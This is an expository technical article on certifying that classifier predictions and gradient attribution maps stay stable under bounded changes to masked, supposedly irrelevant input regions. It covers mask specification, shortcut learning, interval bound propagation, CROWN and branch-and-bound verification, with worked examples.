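# Certified robustness of predictions and attributions to changes in masked input regions

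## Masks, permitted changes and the two guarantees

A chest X-ray often shows a small metal token in one corner, which the radiology technician places on the patient to mark left or right. The token has no bearing on whether the patient has pneumonia, so a network that screens X-rays for pneumonia should give the same answer whatever the token looks like. Certified robustness in masked regions is the branch of machine learning that tries to prove such statements. Someone uses a mask to mark the part of the input that should not matter, and limits how much that part may change. One kind of certificate is a mathematical proof that no permitted change alters the diagnosis. A second kind concerns the model's attribution map, which scores how much each pixel counted towards the diagnosis, and proves that no permitted change moves the map by more than a stated amount.

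The token comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), in which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from three American sources. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so the hospital is a good predictor of the diagnosis. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the probability that a random patient with pneumonia ranks above a random patient without it, with ties counting half; random guessing gives 0.5.) A network trained to identify the hospital was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images, and heatmaps showed that it had learned to detect the token.

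However, those heatmaps come from the network that identifies the hospital system, not the one that detects pneumonia. That network could also identify the hospital system without the token. On average, 35.7 of the 49 subregions of an NIH image were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty. A certificate about the token would therefore not cover the other traces of the hospital in the image.

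### Classifier, mask and permitted changes

Write the input as a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), one per feature; in an image the features are pixel intensities. A classifier f turns x into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Call that class c. The margin is its lead over the runner-up:

g(x) = f_c(x) − max over j ≠ c of f_j(x)

With c fixed at the class predicted for the original x, the prediction at a changed input x′ is still c as long as g(x′) is positive.

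*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, sets up the same problem with the true label in place of the predicted class. Because we use the predicted class here, a certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same, not that it is correct. A network that finds pneumonia in a healthy lung can have a valid certificate, which proves that it would make the same mistake with any permitted version of the token.

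An attribution map is a second list of n numbers, a(x), which assigns each feature a score for its part in the prediction. The basic choice in this literature is the input gradient, the derivative of a model output with respect to each feature:

a(x) = ∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂xₙ)

A large entry means that a small change to that feature would change the output a lot. Published methods differentiate different outputs (a class score, a log-probability, the training loss), and a certificate for one of the resulting maps does not carry over to the others, let alone to a different attribution method. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that all such methods rely on assumptions, and they cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

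The mask m has one entry per feature: 1 for an irrelevant feature, 0 for a relevant one. Soft masks take values in between. The features that the mask marks as irrelevant form the masked region and all the others form the core region. Given a radius ε, the masked perturbation set contains every input that differs from x only in the masked region and only within the limit:

B(x) = { x + m⊙ξ : |ξᵢ| ≤ ε for every i }

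Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Suppose a pixel has intensity 0.6 and ε = 0.1. If its mask entry is 1, the pixel may lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7; if the entry is 0.5, it may lie from 0.55 to 0.65; if the entry is 0, it stays at 0.6. The set is therefore a box, with sides of length zero in the core region. The next section discusses who draws the mask and how large ε must be to cover the changes that matter.

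### The two guarantees

A prediction certificate is a proof that

g(x′) > 0 for every x′ in B(x),

and an attribution certificate is a proof that

‖a(x′) − a(x)‖ ≤ τ for every x′ in B(x).

The number τ is the stated amount. The bars denote a measure of a list's size, such as its largest entry or its Euclidean length, and the certificate must specify which one.

*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) states the attribution guarantee separately for each feature. The difference between the largest and smallest values of each gradient entry over the permitted set must not exceed a limit δᵢ. Because x itself belongs to the set, no entry can then differ from its original value by more than δᵢ, so this version implies the one above. The permitted set is a box with its own width for each feature, and it becomes a masked perturbation set when the core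 features have width zero.

One reason to guarantee both the prediction and the attribution map is that the map can change while the prediction stays the same. According to Sarpong and Commey, it is well documented that an adversary can produce arbitrary attribution maps with negligible changes to the prediction. A prediction certificate therefore does not protect a doctor who checks the heatmap to see whether the network used the lung region of the image.

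Conversely, an attribution certificate can hold even when the prediction is not robust. Suppose the margin is x₁ + 5x₂, with x₂ masked, and take x = (1, 0). The gradient is (1, 5) at every input, so the attribution map is constant and an attribution certificate with τ = 0 holds at any radius. But as the map shows, the model relies on x₂, which it was supposed to ignore, and the margin becomes negative when x₂ drops below −0.2.

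For this reason part of the literature bounds the size of the masked gradient as well as its change. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, work with a number δ* such that

‖m⊙∇f(x′)‖ ≤ δ* for every x′ in B(x).

This is the masked gradient bound. The linear model above has δ* = 5, however steady its map.

### A network with two inputs

Most of the calculations to come use one small network:

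f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂/2) + max(0, x₁ − x₂/2) − 1/2

Each max(0, ·) is a ReLU, the most common nonlinear unit in neural networks, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. There are two classes, and a positive output means class A, so f is the margin whenever the network predicts A. The input is x = (1, 0), and the mask m = (0, 1) means that x₂ should not matter.

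At x both units output 1, so f(x) = 1 + 1 − 1/2 = 1.5. Both units are active, and they contribute (1, 1/2) and (1, −1/2) to the gradient, which sum to (2, 0). Going by this map, the output does not depend on x₂.

With only two inputs, we can check directly how far that is true. Hold x₁ at 1 and vary x₂. While x₂ stays between −2 and 2, the x₂ terms cancel, so the output stays at 1.5 and the gradient at (2, 0). Outside that range, one unit outputs zero, the terms no longer cancel, and f equals 1/2 + |x₂|/2. The gradient jumps to (1, 1/2) when x₂ > 2 and to (1, −1/2) when x₂ < −2. The output therefore never falls below 1.5 and the prediction is safe at every radius, but the attribution map is constant only up to radius 2. Real networks can't be inspected this way, so the guarantees have to be established by other methods.

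### Testing against proof

A masked patch of 4 × 4 pixels with 256 grey levels each has 256¹⁶ possible contents, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Checking a guarantee by trying them all would take around 10²² years at a billion per second. Any practical test of this patch therefore covers only a tiny fraction of them, and passing it implies nothing about the rest unless we know something more about the function.

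This sort of test can easily give the wrong answer for the two-input network. If the radius is 2.1, a tester might draw ten values of x₂ at random from the permitted range. Only values with magnitude between 2 and 2.1 change the gradient, lowering the map's first entry from 2 to 1, and they make up less than 5% of the range. All ten draws miss them with a probability of about 61%, and the tester then wrongly concludes that the map does not change.

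Projected gradient descent is the usual refinement of random draws. It steps repeatedly in the direction that does the most damage and moves the point back whenever it leaves the permitted set. Here it does no better than random draws when started at x, because the gradient is zero until |x₂| reaches 2, so the method has no direction to follow. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) point out in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that the search problem is in general non-convex (it can have many separate peaks) and that nothing guarantees the quality of the answer.

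What a search does deliver is a real input with a real amount of damage. The worst case is at least that bad, so the search has found a lower bound on it. A certificate needs the opposite, a number that the worst case provably cannot exceed. Ghitu and colleagues put their own methods on the two sides of this line: sampling and attack give lower bounds on the worst change in the gradient, and interval arithmetic, which pushes whole ranges of values through the network, gives an upper bound. (For the margin the directions swap, since there the worst case is a minimum. A search finds a margin that the true minimum cannot exceed, and the proof has to supply a floor.)

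Let τ be the largest acceptable change in the map. If the upper bound is at or below τ, the guarantee holds. If the lower bound is above τ, the guarantee is false and the search has found a counterexample. Otherwise, the bounds don't settle whether the guarantee holds.

Wicker and colleagues encountered the in-between case on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays with 784 pixels each. They attacked the attribution map, trying to make it resemble a bright square in a corner of the image. A network with standard training resisted the attacks well, but their method could not certify it. These results do not show whether the network was robust and the upper bound was too loose to prove it, or whether a better attack would have succeeded.

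*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines soundness and completeness for an algorithm that may answer true, false or unknown. The algorithm is sound if it answers true, and so certifies the property, only when the property holds. It is complete if it answers true whenever the property holds. If a sound method is also complete, its answer always settles whether the property holds. Li and colleagues accordingly call a verifier complete if a counterexample exists whenever it refuses to certify.

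Neither soundness nor completeness is worth much alone. An algorithm that always answers "unknown" is sound but certifies nothing. Szász and colleagues observe that a plain search for counterexamples is complete if it answers "true" whenever it finds none, because it will find none when none exist. But such a search is unsound because, like other forms of testing, it can miss counterexamples that do exist.

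Guaranteeing both soundness and completeness can take a lot of computation. Li and colleagues record that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and the complete methods in their survey have worst-case running times that grow exponentially with the number of units. Most methods for masked regions are therefore sound but not complete. For example, the limits that Wicker and colleagues compute for the gradient always contain its true range, but are usually wider than it. Some later methods also relax soundness slightly by allowing a false certificate with some small probability fixed in advance, such as 0.1%. All of these proofs assume exact real arithmetic, but the deployed program rounds numbers and can therefore behave differently.

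### Where the problem came from

Masks were used in training before they came with any guarantee. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) asked people to mark irrelevant features and trained networks with a penalty on the input gradient at the marked entries. One of their tests was Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a 4 × 4 grey swatch in a random corner. The shade of the swatch indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% on the test, compared with 98% and 96% for the same digits without swatches. The swatch is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the intended task. Ross and colleagues report that the penalty let them overcome it.

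The penalty applies only at the training images. Heo and colleagues illustrated the consequence with a problem that had two features, one of them irrelevant. They trained a network until its gradient along the irrelevant feature was nearly zero at all the training points, but the decision boundary still curved with that feature between those points. Strongly smoothing the whole model removed the curve but could reduce accuracy. They instead treated the mask as a description of permitted changes and trained the model to keep its prediction stable under them, in one version using interval bounds on the class scores.

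Wicker and colleagues were concerned about people tampering with attribution maps, and in 2022 they introduced a method that bounds the input gradient over a whole box of inputs, without using a mask. They describe it as the first formal certification of explanation robustness for general networks, to their knowledge. In 2025, Ghitu and colleagues combined this approach with masks by computing such bounds over the masked perturbation set and training the network to keep them small. They also report the gradient fragility, κ, which is the average gap between the certified upper and lower limits on the gradient's entries in a region. Heo and colleagues use the same letter for the radius.

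## Specifying the mask and the permitted changes

Both guarantees cover exactly the inputs in the masked perturbation set B(x). The mask and the radius determine this set before any proof begins, and a proof can be correct even when the set is badly chosen. If the mask is all zeros, for example, B(x) contains only x, and every network gets a valid certificate.

Raising entries of the mask or the radius can only enlarge the set of permitted changes, so a certificate for the larger set also holds for the smaller one. If it is unclear whether a pixel is relevant, marking it as irrelevant gives a stronger guarantee, provided the guarantee is still true and we can prove it.

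### Where masks come from

The most direct way to obtain a mask is to have a person outline the irrelevant region in each image. Heo and colleagues call this laborious and point out that a program can do it when the irrelevant feature appears systematically or is easy to recognise. For example, coloured patches appear next to about half of the benign lesions in ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, and one release of the data includes masks that outline them. For photographs of plant leaves lying in a nutrient solution, Ghitu and colleagues use masks from automatic feature extraction, which separates the leaf from the background. For film reviews, they use a published method that picks out words that correlate with a verdict without expressing one, such as the name "spielberg".

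Salient ImageNet, an annotated subset of the ImageNet photograph collection, builds its masks from neuron-activation maps, which show where in an image one unit of a trained network responds strongly. People judge which regions are irrelevant to each class, and the maps supply the outlines for many images. Heo and colleagues report that this produced masks for 52,521 images in 232 classes, or about 226 per class. Because the outlines depend on the network that supplied the maps, a shortcut that none of its units responds to gets no mask.

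Bounding boxes cost much less to annotate by hand than exact outlines. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, 2023) used them for this reason, and tested training with boxes on only 1% of the images and with overly coarse boxes. The effect on a certificate depends on what the box surrounds. A circle fills about 79% of its bounding box. If the annotator draws a box around a round patch on the skin, the other 21% is skin that the mask wrongly marks as irrelevant, and it may include part of the lesion. If the box surrounds a round lesion and everything outside it counts as irrelevant, the mask is too small, because it omits the background in the corners of the box, and the certificate doesn't cover changes there.

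A network can also learn the mask without annotators. *AIM Amending Inherent Interpretability via Self Supervised Masking* (Alshami, 2025) trains a network to mask unreliable features using only the image labels. However, networks learn shortcuts because they predict those same labels. If a hospital tag predicts the label in every training image, the labels alone give no reason to mask it.

### Four kinds of permitted change

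The usual choice is the box B(x) of radius ε around the current values, which is convenient because interval arithmetic can start from it directly. The radius needs units. If pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a radius of 1 reaches every valid value from any starting point. Many networks instead take normalized pixels, with the mean subtracted and the result divided by the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.25, black and white are 4 units apart, and a radius of 1 covers only a quarter of that distance.

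A second option is to allow any valid pixel value in the masked region. This is still a box, so the same methods apply. It is also tighter than a box of radius 1 that ignores the valid range. For a pixel at 0.95, that box runs from −0.05 to 1.95, and a proof would have to cover all of it even though half the values are impossible. Allowing any valid value also makes the set independent of the original contents of the masked region. Two X-rays that differ only in their tokens therefore have the same set, and one prediction certificate covers both. The drawback is that most of the set consists of images that no camera would produce, such as a token made of random speckles, and these images may be the only reason a proof fails.

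Replacing the masked region with a baseline, such as its average colour, permits only one change. Running the network once on the new image gives the exact result, so no bounds are needed. The result holds only for that colour, because a network's output may stay the same with a skin-coloured patch but change with a blue one.

Text needs a different kind of set, since no word lies halfway between "good" and "bad". Ghitu and colleagues start from a list of irrelevant words and replace any that occur in a review with others from the list. With 20 words on the list and 3 places to fill, there are 8,000 versions of the review, which a computer can check one by one. With 10 places, there are about 10¹³. Ghitu and colleagues instead search one place at a time, keeping the word that gives the largest gradient. This takes only 200 trials for 10 places, but it yields a lower bound on the worst case,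 so it cannot provide a certificate.

Substitution also excludes insertion, deletion and changes of position. In their training reviews, "spielberg" begins every positive review and "jonah" begins every negative one, but in the test reviews one of the two names appears at a random position. Swapping the names in place doesn't cover this change of position.

### Why a small radius misses the practical threat

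Suppose the metal token on an X-ray has intensity 0.95 and the background behind it 0.10. Removing the token changes its pixels by 0.85. With a radius of 0.03, those pixels can vary only between 0.92 and 0.98. The certificate covers faint noise on the token, but not its removal or its replacement with another hospital's token.

A network can satisfy all the guarantees while relying entirely on a shortcut in the masked region. Suppose the mask covers a grey swatch in the corner of each digit image, and each of the ten digits has its own shade, evenly spaced from black to white, so that neighbouring shades are 0.11 apart. Consider a classifier that ignores the digit, averages the swatch, and picks the digit with the nearest shade. Its answer changes only when the average moves by more than 0.055, so with ε = 0.05 it has a valid prediction certificate for every training image. If its class scores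 are also constant within 0.05 of each shade, the input gradient is zero throughout the permitted set. The attribution certificate then holds with τ = 0, and the masked gradient bound is δ* = 0.

Heo and colleagues observed a similar effect in training. In their version of Decoy MNIST, half of each image is a coloured decoy that reveals the label in training but is misleading at test time. They trained networks to withstand the worst change to the decoy that projected gradient descent could find within a given radius. With a radius of 0.1, average test accuracy was 19.1%, not much better than an ordinary network's 15.1%. It rose to 74.6% with a radius of 2 and fell to 57.0% with a radius of 5. When they added a gradient penalty, accuracy was 58.5% with a radius of 0.1 and 96.9% with a radius of 3.

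Heo and colleagues chose the radius in these experiments by tuning. For the networks trained with interval bounds, they considered maximum radii from 0.01 to 2 and usually took the largest at which training converged. This is reasonable if the aim is an accurate network, but the radius for a certificate should be based on the change that someone wants to rule out.

They also tested the networks on benign ISIC images after replacing the coloured patch with its mean value, so that it resembled the surrounding skin. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for networks trained against projected gradient descent and from 98.5% to 81.6% for networks trained with interval bounds. The standard deviations over three runs were 17 and 16.5 points, so the comparison between the two methods is weak. Still, the networks trained with interval bounds lost about 17 points. A certificate that covered the replacement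 would have ruled out a changed prediction, so for at least that share of the images, either the new patch lay outside the box or the original image had no valid certificate.

### Soft masks

A mask entry of 0.5 halves the permitted change. With ε = 1, a token pixel at 0.95 may then fall only to 0.45, not to the 0.10 it would have without the token.

A mask entry of 0.5 lets a pixel move half as far as an entry of 1 does, but annotators rarely mean this by 0.5. An annotator may be only half sure that the pixel belongs to the token, two annotators may have disagreed, or the edge of the token may run through the pixel. Activation maps also give fractional values, because they fade gradually towards the edge of a region. None of these is a reason to think that the pixel can move exactly half as far as its neighbours. The same entry also halves the pixel's gradient in the masked gradient bound,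 so a derivative of 4 counts as 2.

An easy fix is to round all doubtful entries up to 1. Rounding up can only enlarge the set of permitted changes, so a certificate for the rounded mask also holds for the soft one. The risk is that some doubtful pixels are relevant. If an annotator wants to permit smaller changes at certain pixels, giving each pixel its own radius in stated units is clearer.

### What the mask has to get right

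The mask has to cover the whole shortcut. Heo and colleagues note that the ISIC masks identify only the patch, although the images with patches also show the lesion at a consistently smaller scale. A network could still use the scale to recognise these images, whatever changes were made to the patch.

The mask must not cover core evidence. If a token lies over part of a lung, the permitted changes include painting a shadow there or erasing one. A certificate would then prove that the network ignores possible signs of disease there, while a failure to certify might only mean that the network uses the lung as it should.

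**A mask can separate relevant from irrelevant features only if they occupy different pixels.** In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that matched the label, or a colour cast over the whole image. For some networks, they added training images that kept only the garment and filled the rest with the mean background colour. This clearly improved accuracy when the shortcut changed, both for squares and for strongly correlated backgrounds. The gains were weaker and less systematic for colour casts, which also tint the garment and so remain when the background changes. The study did not compute certificates, but the same problem applies to them.

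Suppose the color cast adds the same amount, up to 0.1, to the red value of every pixel. If x is the image without the cast, the permitted images are {x + tc : 0 ≤ t ≤ 0.1}, where c is 1 for every red value and 0 for the rest. They form a line segment along which all red values change together. A mask can't describe this set exactly, because marking all red values as irrelevant would also let each one change separately, which could redraw the garment.

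**The mask must not depend on pixels that may change.** If a program marks every pixel above 0.9 as part of the token, and someone repaints the token at 0.5, the program returns an empty mask. The new image's certificate is then trivial because it covers only that image. If the deployed system also blanks out the masked region before classifying the image, a change to the token can alter the mask and therefore which core pixels reach the network, so the proof has to cover the masking program too. Dembinsky and colleagues avoided this dependence by computing their mask from the clothing picture before pasting that picture onto the background. (Their mask marks the garment with 1, the reverse of the convention for m.) A new photograph has no such earlier picture, although a tag that always appears in the same place could have a fixed mask.

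To certify an input, such as a new patient's image, we need a mask for it. Training can still use images without masks, but they contribute nothing to the mask-based part of the objective. ISIC has masks only for benign lesions with a patch, which make up about 45% of its 21,654 images.

The gap is in an awkward place. A network that has learned to associate patches with benign lesions is most dangerous when a patch appears next to a cancer. To certify a photograph of a cancer against this, the mask would have to cover skin that is bare now but where a patch could go. Outlining the patches that already exist only tells us about removing or recolouring them. (Some methods avoid the need for a supplied mask by considering every position that a patch could take.)

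### Missing and damaged masks

Ghitu and colleagues tested how much missing or wrong masks harm training. They used Decoy MNIST and Decoy DERM, a similar data set of skin-lesion images with a coloured swatch in one corner. They measured worst-group accuracy, the network's accuracy on the group of test images it classifies worst.

One experiment reduced the number of training images and masks together. The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues performed poorly under this reduction, while the version of the paper's own method that uses interval bounds on the gradient lost less than 10% accuracy on both data sets.

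Ghitu and colleagues then kept all the Decoy MNIST images and removed only masks. At first this made hardly any difference to the methods that used weight decay, a penalty on the size of a network's weights that smooths the whole function. They suspected that weight decay was responsible for much of the benefit attributed to the masks, so they repeated the experiment and reduced weight decay in proportion to the number of masks. This time, the older gradient penalty and the interval training of Heo and colleagues deteriorated quickly. The versions of the new method that use sampling and attacks deteriorated much less. The interval version, which used no weight decay here, was unaffected until there were no masks. Ghitu and colleagues say that masks for 20% of the training examples are enough to mitigate shortcut learning effectively.

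That figure may not hold for other shortcuts. The swatch in Decoy MNIST is always in one of four corners, so a few masks cover every possible position. On Decoy DERM, which has larger swatches and harder images, most methods lost some accuracy with fewer masks.

Finally, they damaged the masks in four ways, while also varying how many were available. Their text ranks the effects and leaves the sizes to plotted curves:

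| Damage to the mask | Effect on worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Enlarged in place | The most harmful |
| Shifted slightly, still overlapping the swatch | Harmful, especially with the large masks of Decoy DERM |
| Moved far from the swatch | Harmful, especially on Decoy DERM, but partly offset by strong gradients in the wrongly marked region |
| Shrunk in place | Minimal |

They attribute this to enlarged and shifted masks suppressing core features that the network needs. They advise practitioners to care more about the quality of masks than the number.

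For certification, unlike training, an enlarged mask is safer than a shrunken one. A certificate for an enlarged mask also covers the correct mask, so we can rely on it if we can obtain it. A shrunken mask does little harm in training, because the network can learn to ignore a swatch from most of its pixels, but a certificate for that mask proves nothing about changes at the swatch's edge. It may therefore make sense to use a tight mask for training and a larger one for certification.

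### More than one shortcut

Even with a perfect mask for one shortcut, a network can still depend on another. Ghitu and colleagues call this a key limitation and credit the point to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023), which reports that mitigating one shortcut amplifies others.

This can happen, for example, when a model estimates the severity of a disease from three noisy measurements: a hospital tag, the style of the lettering on the image, and the lungs. Their errors are independent, with variances of 1/4, 1 and 4. The most accurate weighted average weights each measurement in proportion to one over its variance, which gives 0.76 for the tag, 0.19 for the lettering and 0.05 for the lungs. If the tag is masked and its weight is forced to zero, the best weights become 0.80 for the lettering and 0.20 for the lungs. The model then has a valid certificate for the tag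 at any radius, but it relies on the lettering about four times as much as before.

Ghitu and colleagues reply that the problem arises mainly when people identify the shortcuts or obtain the masks. They believe the method can suppress shortcuts effectively if the masks capture them accurately. This is a fair defence of the training method, and in the example, masking the lettering as well would leave only the lungs. But it assumes that someone can list all the shortcuts and that masking them leaves the evidence intact. In the NIH X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, the subregions that were each enough to identify the hospital system made up 73% of the image on average. Masking all of them would very likely cover part of the lungs.

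## Certifying the prediction by bounding the output

Certifying a prediction requires a positive lower bound on the margin that holds everywhere in B(x). Interval arithmetic takes the least computation of any method for finding a lower bound.

Heo and colleagues apply this to masks by starting with the masked perturbation set, which is the box [x − εm, x + εm]. They propagate the box through the network layer by layer to get a lower and an upper limit for every class score, then compare the correct class's lower limit with the upper limit of each other class. A certificate uses the predicted class instead of the correct one. If the predicted class's lower limit is above every other class's upper limit, no input in the box can change the prediction.

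### Interval bound propagation

The middle step is interval bound propagation (IBP), which needs one rule for linear layers and another for activations. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each range by its midpoint μ and its half-width r. At the input, μ = x and r = εm. A linear layer with weights W and offsets b turns these into

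μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is W without its minus signs. The signs drop out because, in the worst case for a unit, every input sits at whichever end of its range does the most damage, so all the contributions add up.

The other rule covers monotonic activations, such as ReLUs and sigmoids, which never decrease as their input increases. The new limits are the activation's values at the two ends of the range, so a ReLU turns [−1, 3] into [0, 3]. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

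The mask affects only the starting half-widths. Core features have half-width zero and drop out of |W| r, so the widths of the first-layer ranges depend only on the weights of masked features. For a 4 × 4 swatch in an image of 784 pixels, the sum has 16 terms instead of 784. If the weights are of similar size, the first-layer ranges are about 49 times narrower than if the whole image could vary.

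### Bounding the difference between two scores

Comparing the lowest score of one class with the highest score of another can fail to certify a robust prediction. Suppose the last hidden unit outputs h, which lies between 0 and 1, and the scores are 3h + 1 for class A and 2h for class B. The lowest score for A is 1 and the highest for B is 2, so the comparison fails. But these scores can't occur together, because the first requires h = 0 and the second requires h = 1. For any given h, A's score exceeds B's by h + 1, which is at least 1, so A always scores higher.

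Gowal and colleagues therefore merge the last linear layer with the subtraction and bound the difference directly. If W_c and W_j are the rows of weights for the predicted class and a rival, the half-width of the difference becomes |W_c − W_j| r instead of |W_c| r + |W_j| r. The new half-width can't be larger, because |a − b| ≤ |a| + |b|. Repeating this for each rival and taking the smallest lower bound on the difference gives a lower bound on the margin.

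### The two-input network

The network from the first section has only one output, f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂/2) + max(0, x₁ − x₂/2) − 1/2, which is already the margin of class A. At x = (1, 0) with x₂ masked, the input to each ReLU lies between 1 − ε/2 and 1 + ε/2. IBP then gives these results:

| Radius ε | Each unit before its ReLU | Each unit after its ReLU | IBP limits on f | True range of f |
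|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.5, 1.5] | [0.5, 1.5] | [0.5, 2.5] | 1.5 exactly |
| 2.5 | [−0.25, 2.25] | [0, 2.25] | [−0.5, 4] | [1.5, 1.75] |
| 4 | [−1, 3] | [0, 3] | [−0.5, 5.5] | [1.5, 2.5] |

IBP certifies the prediction at ε = 1 but not at 2.5 or 4, although the prediction is safe at every radius. Its lower bound is 1.5 − ε for ε up to 2, so it stops certifying at ε = 1.5.

This happens because IBP bounds each unit separately, without accounting for the x₂ they share. An output of −0.5 at ε = 4 would require x₂ to be about −4 for the first unit and about +4 for the second, which no single input can satisfy. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in models that add up separate components, where each component gets its own "private copy" of the feature. In the paper's example, two components add up to 1 whether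 the shared feature is 0 or 1, but with private copies the total can fall to −4.

This loss grows with depth. Suppose that each unit takes 100 inputs with weights randomly set to 0.1 or −0.1. The contributions of ordinary signals mostly cancel, so the signals stay roughly the same size from layer to layer. But the terms in |W| r are never negative and can't cancel, so the half-widths grow tenfold in each layer. ReLUs cut off the negative part of each range, which slows the growth but doesn't stop it. Heo and colleagues therefore recommend IBP only for networks with fewer than four layers. Gowal and colleagues also call its bounds quite weak for networks in general, though a network trained with IBP can learn weights that make them tight.

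### Linear relaxation

A tighter method tracks how each unit depends on the input. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which replaces every nonlinear unit with one straight line above it and another below.

Suppose the input z to a ReLU lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the unit passes z through unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs zero, so in both cases one line describes it exactly. Otherwise the unit is unstable: it is active for some inputs in the box and inactive for others. The upper line then joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph:

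max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The lower line is az, and any slope a from 0 to 1 is valid. Zhang and colleagues use a = 1 when u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. For curved activations such as the sigmoid, they use tangents and chords.

CROWN finds a lower bound on the margin by working backwards from the output. It uses the lower line for each unit that contributes with a positive weight and the upper line for each unit with a negative weight. The result is a linear function of the input features that lies below the margin throughout the box. CROWN minimizes this function by setting each masked feature to whichever end of its range lowers the value.

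In the two-input network, u = 1 + ε/2 is always at least as large as |l|, so the rule selects the line z below each unstable ReLU. Since max(0, z) ≥ z,

f ≥ (x₁ + x₂/2) + (x₁ − x₂/2) − 1/2 = 2x₁ − 1/2 = 1.5

at every radius. The x₂ terms cancel before the method looks for the worst case, so it never treats x₂ as two different numbers. The upper lines are equally good here. At ε = 4 they are 3(z + 1)/4, and their sum minus 1/2 is 2.5, the true maximum.

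CROWN's extra precision takes more computing time. For a network with m layers of n units each, its running time grows as m²n³, because it must first compute limits for every earlier layer, while IBP's grows as mn². Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, an older method that gives the upper and lower lines the same slope, on a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. CROWN increased the average certified radius from 0.00134 to 0.00169 and the average time from 9 to 17 seconds.

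### Branch and bound

Linear relaxation isn't always exact, or even better than IBP. Let x₂ vary from −1 to 1 and take the margin

g = 0.2 + max(0, x₂) − max(0, x₂ − 0.5)

The true minimum of g is 0.2, which occurs whenever x₂ ≤ 0. CROWN's rule bounds the first ReLU from below by the line x₂ and the second from above by the line (x₂ + 1)/4. These bounds give g ≥ 0.75x₂ − 0.05, which falls to −0.8 at x₂ = −1. IBP gives a lower bound of −0.3.

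Changing the slope of the first line from 1 to 1/4 raises the floor to −0.05. A later version of the method, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes automatically, but no slope does better than −0.05 here, so the certificate still fails.

The remedy is to split the problem into two cases:

- If x₂ ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs exactly x₂. The input to the second now runs only from −0.5 to 0.5, so its upper line is x₂/2. This gives g ≥ 0.2 + x₂/2, which is at least 0.2.
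- If x₂ ≤ 0, both ReLUs output zero, so g = 0.2.

Every permitted input falls under one of the cases, so the prediction holds.

Branch and bound repeats this until it reaches an answer. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes the search as a tree in which each split fixes one ReLU as active or inactive. The verifier computes new bounds at every node. It abandons a branch if the bounds rule out a counterexample there, and stops if it finds a real one. Once every ReLU on a branch is fixed, the network is linear there and the answer is exact, so the method is complete given enough time.

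Elsaleh and colleagues also reuse results across related problems. If a combination of active and inactive units rules out a counterexample in one box, it also rules one out in any smaller box inside that box. A search for the largest safe radius can therefore reuse these combinations whenever the radius shrinks. In their experiments, this made verification up to 1.9 times as fast.

### Why exact verification is hard

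With k unstable ReLUs, the tree can have 2ᵏ branches, or about 10¹² for k = 40. Good bounds usually remove most of them, but there is strong reason to think no method can always avoid exponential growth.

Suppose a logical formula is made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause is true. Each variable becomes a feature between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For this clause, the ReLU max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c)) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Each variable also adds a term such as a − max(0, 2a − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between.

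Let the margin be the sum of all these terms. It is zero when the features are all 0 or 1 and satisfy every clause, and positive otherwise. If every feature is set to 0.5 and masked, and ε = 0.5, the prediction certificate exists exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. A fast and exact verifier could therefore quickly decide whether any such formula is satisfiable, which most computer scientists believe no algorithm can do.

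This makes the search for a counterexample at least as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. The search is also in NP, because the network becomes linear once the active units are specified, and a linear program can then quickly determine whether that combination contains a counterexample. Since it has both properties, the search is NP-complete.

The result concerns the worst case. One benchmark in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, consists of 100 formulas with 2 to 100 variables, encoded as ReLU networks in much the same way, and four of the competing verifiers solved all 100.

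**A small masked region helps because fewer units can change.** Suppose a 28 × 28 image has a 4 × 4 swatch in the corner, and the network's first two layers are 3 × 3 convolutions that keep the image size. Each unit in the first layer takes input from a 3 × 3 window, so the swatch can affect only 25 of the 784 positions in that layer and 36 in the second. The other units in these layers each have a single known value and never need splitting. A fully connected layer removes this advantage because each of its units takes input from the whole image.

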